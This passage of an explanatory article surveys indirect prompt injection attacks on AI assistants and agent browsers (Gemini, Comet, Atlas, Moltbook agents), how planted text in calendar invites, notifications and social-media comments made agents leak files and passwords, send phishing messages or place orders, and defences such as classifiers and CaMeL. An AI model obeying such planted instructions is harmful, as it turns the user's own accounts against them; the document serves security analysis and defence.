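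The paper's subtitle describes the attacks as practical and "in production", while Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement. The worm is theoretical, since nobody built it, but the researchers filmed other attacks on Google's own products. In a longer statement, Google credits them with helping it "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack". Google could fairly have said that the researchers attacked only themselves. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* describes such attacks as "exceedingly rare" and quotes Andy Wen, a security director at Google Workspace, who expects the problem to "be with us for a while".

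In December 2025 the security company Noma disclosed another attack, GeminiJack, on Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies. A shared document, an email or a calendar invitation could make the assistant leak company data without the user clicking anything. Like Morris II, the attack relied on RAG. Google fixed the flaw before it caused any harm, according to an SC Media report summarised in the OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025).

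In January 2026 another security company, Miggo, demonstrated an attack closer to the original. An invitation could make Gemini summarise the victim's private meetings and write the summary into the description of a new calendar event, where the attacker could read it, as SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* explains. Removing suspicious links would not stop this attack, because the data did not leave through a link. The attack also needed no second agent, since creating events is part of the calendar agent's job. Under the 2025 study's categories it was tool misuse, which had seemed fairly harmless when the example was a deleted meeting. Google has patched the flaw, according to the OECD's *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposes Private Calendar Data* (2026).

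Miggo's result also casts doubt on the "unlikely" score. Nassi and colleagues had assumed that beating good defences would take an AI expert, a cluster of processors and several months. Miggo got past Google's defences with ordinary sentences, as Çıtak (2026) describes in *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites*. This is an imperfect test of the estimate, because Google's defences were not exactly the ones Nassi and colleagues had in mind. Cohen also returned to calendar invitations in an attack on the AI browser Comet.

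Yair found a way to attack Gemini through Android notifications, without a calendar or an email address. Gemini can read out a phone's notifications and reply to them, and it treated their text as instructions. Anyone who could make a notification appear on the phone could therefore attack it, and The Hacker News (2026) quotes Yair calling the possible sources "effectively infinite". The 2025 paper had warned of a similar risk with assistants that automatically summarise incoming messages.

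Jungco (2026) reports in *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* that a malicious notification from WhatsApp, Slack or a text message could change what Gemini said aloud, fake a message from a known contact, trigger connected tools or plant a false memory. SafeBreach published the finding in June 2026 and found no sign that anyone had used the attack against real victims. TechRadar reports that Google had fixed the problem in November 2025.

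That fix was better classifiers, which can learn to recognise this kind of notification. But notification text still reaches a model that can use tools, so a differently worded message might get through. Companies that sell security reported all three later attacks, but Google patched each flaw, which is good evidence that the flaws were real.

Google's AI security team now says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). The team collects new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, then generates variants of them to retrain its classifiers and the Gemini model. A central set of rules governs confirmations, links and which tools may follow one another, and staff can change these rules faster than they can retrain a model.

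Gavish says Gemini has become much better at ignoring planted instructions. The post doesn't include attack success rates from before or after the improvements, so outsiders can't tell from it how often an invitation like the one in Tel Aviv would still work. Its only figure is a 75% increase in the generation of synthetic test data.

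## AI browsers and agent networks: Comet, Moltbook and Atlas

Gemini could reach only the services and apps that Google had connected to it. The agent in an AI browser can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms on any website the user can open. If Maya has logged in to her email, her bank and a shop, the agent can act as her in all three. In 2026 Zenity Labs published attacks on two AI browsers, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, and an experiment on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

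### One agent in every account

Since the mid-1990s, browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which prevents one website's code from reading another site's pages or acting on them. For example, a malicious page in one tab can't read the email open in another. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* explains that an agent gets around this policy without breaking it, because it works across all the tabs under the user's identity. Anyone who can steer the agent from one page can reach every open account.

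Zenity Labs compares this with cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a malicious page makes the browser send a request to a site where the user has logged in. Web developers block forged requests by putting a secret token in their forms, where an outside page can't read it. The token doesn't stop a hijacked agent, because the agent fills in the real form on the real site. Strong passwords don't help either, since the user has already logged in. Eriksen, a critic quoted in Fortune (2025), objects that AI browsers lack "strong isolation or a clear permission model".

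### Comet: local files and a password vault

Cohen described the first attack on Comet in March 2026, in Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*. The attacker sent a calendar invitation that looked like an ordinary job interview, with instructions further down, where few people would scroll. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent went to the attacker's website and from there to the files on the user's computer. It read a file of dummy credentials and sent the contents out in a web address, much as Gemini had leaked meeting titles. In one version Comet warned the user only after sending the data, and in another, which ran in the background, it gave no warning.

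An ordinary browser opens local files only if the user goes to them, but Perplexity had let Comet's model decide whether a task required them. Zenity calls the attack zero-click, though it was half-click by the standard of Cohen's Gemini paper.

Perplexity rated the flaw critical and changed the browser's code so that the agent could not open local files, whatever the model's output. Zenity found a way past the first version of this block within four days and confirmed a corrected version on 13 February 2026. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, an overview of the company's attacks on AI browsers, later reported a second bypass. Zenity has disclosed it to Perplexity but doesn't say whether Perplexity has fixed it.

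Zenity Labs' second *PerplexedBrowser* post covers an attack on users of 1Password, a password manager that works with Comet through a browser extension. In Cohen's tests, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and signed in to the user's vault automatically. Another invitation caused Comet to open the vault, reveal a stored password and send it to the attacker. In a longer version, Comet changed the account's master password and sent the attacker the Secret Key, a second code that 1Password requires on any new device. Multi-factor authentication would have stopped the attacker from logging in with these, but would not have protected the passwords Comet could read in the open vault.

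1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability, because the attack did not break its encryption or its login system. It still added settings that turn off automatic sign-in and make the extension ask before it fills in a password. Perplexity improved its detection of planted instructions, made Comet stricter about asking for confirmation and let companies block the agent from chosen sites.

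It is less clear how far this solved the problem. Zenity (2026) announced that Perplexity had addressed the underlying issue before publication. According to Cohen's post, however, users had to switch on the strongest protections themselves. The Decoder likewise reported that the default configuration remained exposed. 1Password can fairly argue that the fault began in Comet, but an eight-hour unlock is a riskier default when the browser contains an agent that strangers can influence.

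### Intent collision

Cohen calls the mechanism "intent collision". The agent merges the user's harmless request and the attacker's instructions into a single plan, with no reliable way to tell them apart. The planted text presents the attacker's goal as something the user's task requires, so that opening a file looks like part of accepting a meeting. It doesn't need to tell the agent to abandon the task. This is a form of indirect prompt injection rather than a new kind of attack, but the term helps explain why a filter that looks for blatant attempts to override the user can miss it.

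Cohen says these attacks "do not target a single application bug" but exploit "the execution model and trust boundaries of AI agents", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities*. The best evidence for this is that the family of attacks Zenity calls PleaseFix affects products from five companies: Comet, Atlas, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Edge.

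Perplexity's fix complicates the claim, because programmers could stop Comet from opening local files even though they could not stop the model from mistaking one person's instructions for another's. AI browsers seem to share this problem, but the harm depends on what each browser lets its agent do.

### Moltbook: counting agents with a link

Moltbook launched in early 2026 as a discussion site where AI agents post, comment and vote while humans watch. It is a companion to OpenClaw, the agent program that AgentWorm targets. By default, a connected agent checks the site every 30 minutes and reads new posts without anyone reviewing them first.

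Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes how Cohen and his colleague João Donato tried to find out how many agents were really active and whether posts could direct them. They published posts proposing a network to help agents coordinate, with a link to a website they controlled, and upvoted the posts from several accounts of their own. The website did nothing harmful to agents that followed the link, but it recorded their IP addresses. Unlike the Gemini tests, this experiment involved strangers' agents.

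In less than a week, the website logged over 1,600 visits from over 1,000 "agent endpoints" in more than 70 countries. Each endpoint is a unique IP address, so the number of endpoints may differ from the number of agents. Several agents in one office can share an address, and one agent can use several addresses in a week. Cohen and Donato say they recorded only agents, but they don't explain how they excluded people or web crawlers that followed the same links.

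A Zenity product page gives lower figures for the campaign, with over 900 endpoints and over 1,400 requests. These are probably from an earlier count, since the ratio of requests to endpoints is almost the same. The 14 countries that Cohen and Donato list account for 828 addresses, which fits either total. They refer only to "hundreds" of agents in their conclusion, so "roughly a thousand addresses" is a safer description than "a thousand agents".

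Both figures are far below what Moltbook's activity suggested. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* quotes the AI developer Andrej Karpathy marvelling at the site, and some posts had more than 100,000 comments. Cohen and Donato found that the same posts stayed at the top for weeks, so agents kept returning to them and adding comments.

They regard their count as a lower bound. A new post stayed visible for only five to ten minutes, so an agent checking every half-hour had between a one-in-six and a one-in-three chance of seeing it. But the campaign published many posts over several days, so a regularly active agent had repeated chances to see one. The agent population could be much larger than the count only if most agents missed the posts or ignored the link.

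The experiment is weaker evidence of danger, because following a link is normal behaviour for an agent that browses the web. Cohen and Donato write that an attacker could have used far more harmful instructions, but they did not test whether agents would obey them. In their laboratory, agents running GPT-5.2 and Claude models largely ignored posts with simple prompt injections and responded better to posts that told a story. Other agents on Moltbook republished variations of the posts, which is more worrying because a worm could spread in the same way. Cohen and Donato report no response from Moltbook.

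OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later simulation in which an agent with a browsing task could find a message board that urged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% is not an estimate of how often the model would follow such instructions on Moltbook.

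### Atlas: phishing messages and an Amazon order

Zenity Labs calls Atlas the most hardened AI browser it has tested. Atlas's agent has no access to local files and must pass several checks before it can take sensitive actions. In August 2026 Zenity Labs published two attacks on Atlas that each began with a comment under a popular post on X.

In the first, a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread. The comment sent the agent to the attacker's website, and the agent then sent a phishing message from the user's WhatsApp account to every contact. In the second, the agent filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, and the order went through on the user's card.

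Most of Atlas's protections were what Zenity Labs calls soft boundaries, which are classifiers or model instructions used to judge whether a page looks malicious or whether the user really wants an action. They did not stop either attack, and neither did the instruction to ask the user before sending a message. The final purchase was protected by a hard boundary, a limit in Atlas's code, and the researchers never broke it. But it covered only Atlas's own actions, and another AI system placed the order after mistaking Atlas for the customer.

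Zenity reported both attacks to OpenAI on 11 January 2026. OpenAI acknowledged "meaningful risks" the following month but issued no patch. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also describes the attacks as unpatched, along with another in which an email made Claude in Chrome leak the user's inbox. Anthropic classified Zenity's reports about Claude as "informative".

Zenity Labs argues that there is no bug to patch, because an AI browser's job is to read content and act on it. That is true of the hijacking, but some of what followed can be fixed. OpenAI could require a confirmation outside the agent's control before any order, however the agent tries to place it. 1Password already does something similar with a pop-up that the agent can't see.

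The evidence is also getting old, because the attacks date from January or earlier and Zenity Labs reports no tests on the models OpenAI has released since. It gives no success rates for the attacks either.

### What training can achieve

Before Zenity reported the attacks, OpenAI had explained its approach in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). An automated attacker writes planted instructions, tries them on a simulated Atlas and learns from the results. OpenAI then trains the browser's model to resist the attacks that worked. In one successful attack, an email got Atlas to send the user's resignation when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. After the update, Atlas detected the attack.

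Cohen replied eight days later in Zenity Labs' *Hardening OpenAI's Atlas*. He called the work impressive and thought OpenAI was heading in the right direction. But he argued that training covers "what has already been seen", while new wordings and longer sequences of actions will always lie outside it.

Cohen also doubted that asking users to confirm actions would provide enough protection. Atlas asked for confirmation inconsistently in his tests, and people who see many requests start approving them out of habit. An attacker who controls what the agent reads may also influence what it asks the user to approve. Using Atlas without logging in, as OpenAI advises, is safer, but Cohen points out that many of the most useful tasks need an account.

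Published attack success rates have fallen a long way since then. OpenAI reports that 0.21% of indirect injections succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in its internal tests, down from 3.77% for the model before it. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, that result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%.

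Both companies also use tests from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public prompt injection competitions. One of these competitions is described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes. Google's most recent comparable figures, reported by SecurityWeek, are from 2025 and come from an attack that keeps revising its text until it works.

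| Company | Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 27.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 8.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Anthropic | Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 5.5% (Opus 4.8) | 2.0% (Opus 5) |
| Google | Adaptive attack by email | 99.8% (Gemini 2.0) | 53.6% (Gemini 2.5) |

The figures are attack success rates, so lower is better. They show each company's progress but can't be used to rank the companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have used different sets of Gray Swan attacks and Google ran a different kind of test.

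OpenAI's two results give Cohen's argument some support. At a failure rate of 0.21%, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, well below the 8.5% in the outside test. The internal test relies on GPT-Red, whose methods OpenAI also uses in training, so Astra may do better against attacks that resemble its training. Gray Swan's attacks could also be harder. GPT-Red is itself a strong attacker. According to OpenAI, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios in a replica of an earlier injection competition, compared with 13% for humans.

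How well an agent resists prompt injection also depends heavily on its setting. In June 2026 Willison described a public challenge to extract a secret from an OpenClaw agent by email. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with explicit rules against obeying emails, and 6,000 attempts failed. But VentureBeat reports that when the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts the figure rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. An agent's success in protecting one well-defended secret is therefore poor evidence that it would be safe in a browser, where it sees more untrusted material and has more ways to do harm.

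Classifiers and other safeguards around the model add protection. Anthropic found that improved safeguards cut the success rate of browser attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%.

The evidence on asking users for confirmation is more mixed. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For Astra, which was already more careful, they fell only from 6.8% to 4.3%, and data leaks stayed about the same. These tests measure careless mistakes more than resistance to an attacker.

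### Limits that hold whatever the agent reads

Other researchers accept that planted text will sometimes fool a model, and try to limit what it can do next. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which introduces a system called CaMeL. It splits the work between two models and an ordinary program:

1. One model sees the user's request but no untrusted material, and writes the plan as a short piece of code.
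2. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts the details the plan needs, such as a date. It has no tools.
3. The program runs the plan, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action.

If Maya asks such a system to accept a meeting, the invitation can supply the date but can't add a step that opens her files. The system needs the tracking in the third step because an attacker could leave the plan alone and change a detail, such as the address Maya's assistant sends a document to. The rules can then block the email or ask Maya to approve it.

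On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, while an undefended system completed 84%. CaMeL therefore completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks. The security guarantee covers actions and the flow of data, but not the wording of an answer, so Maya's summary could still end with praise for the lemon cake.

Microsoft's Fides, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists among the company's defences, relies more on labels, which record whether each piece of data comes from a trusted source and who may see it. Anything the agent derives from untrusted data is also untrusted, and a fixed rule can forbid, for example, sending a private file in response to an untrusted message. Because a single untrusted email could soon make everything the agent does untrusted, Fides can hide such text from the planning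 model and pass on only a narrow answer, such as yes or no. These restrictions hinder tasks in which the user wants the agent to act on a stranger's instructions.

Both designs are harder to apply to AI browsers. A browser agent often can't plan its next click until it has read the page, and a thread on X mixes the post the user cares about with comments from anyone. Barring the agent from password managers and banks is a much cruder limit, but it doesn't require judging which text to trust, and Comet already has a setting for it.
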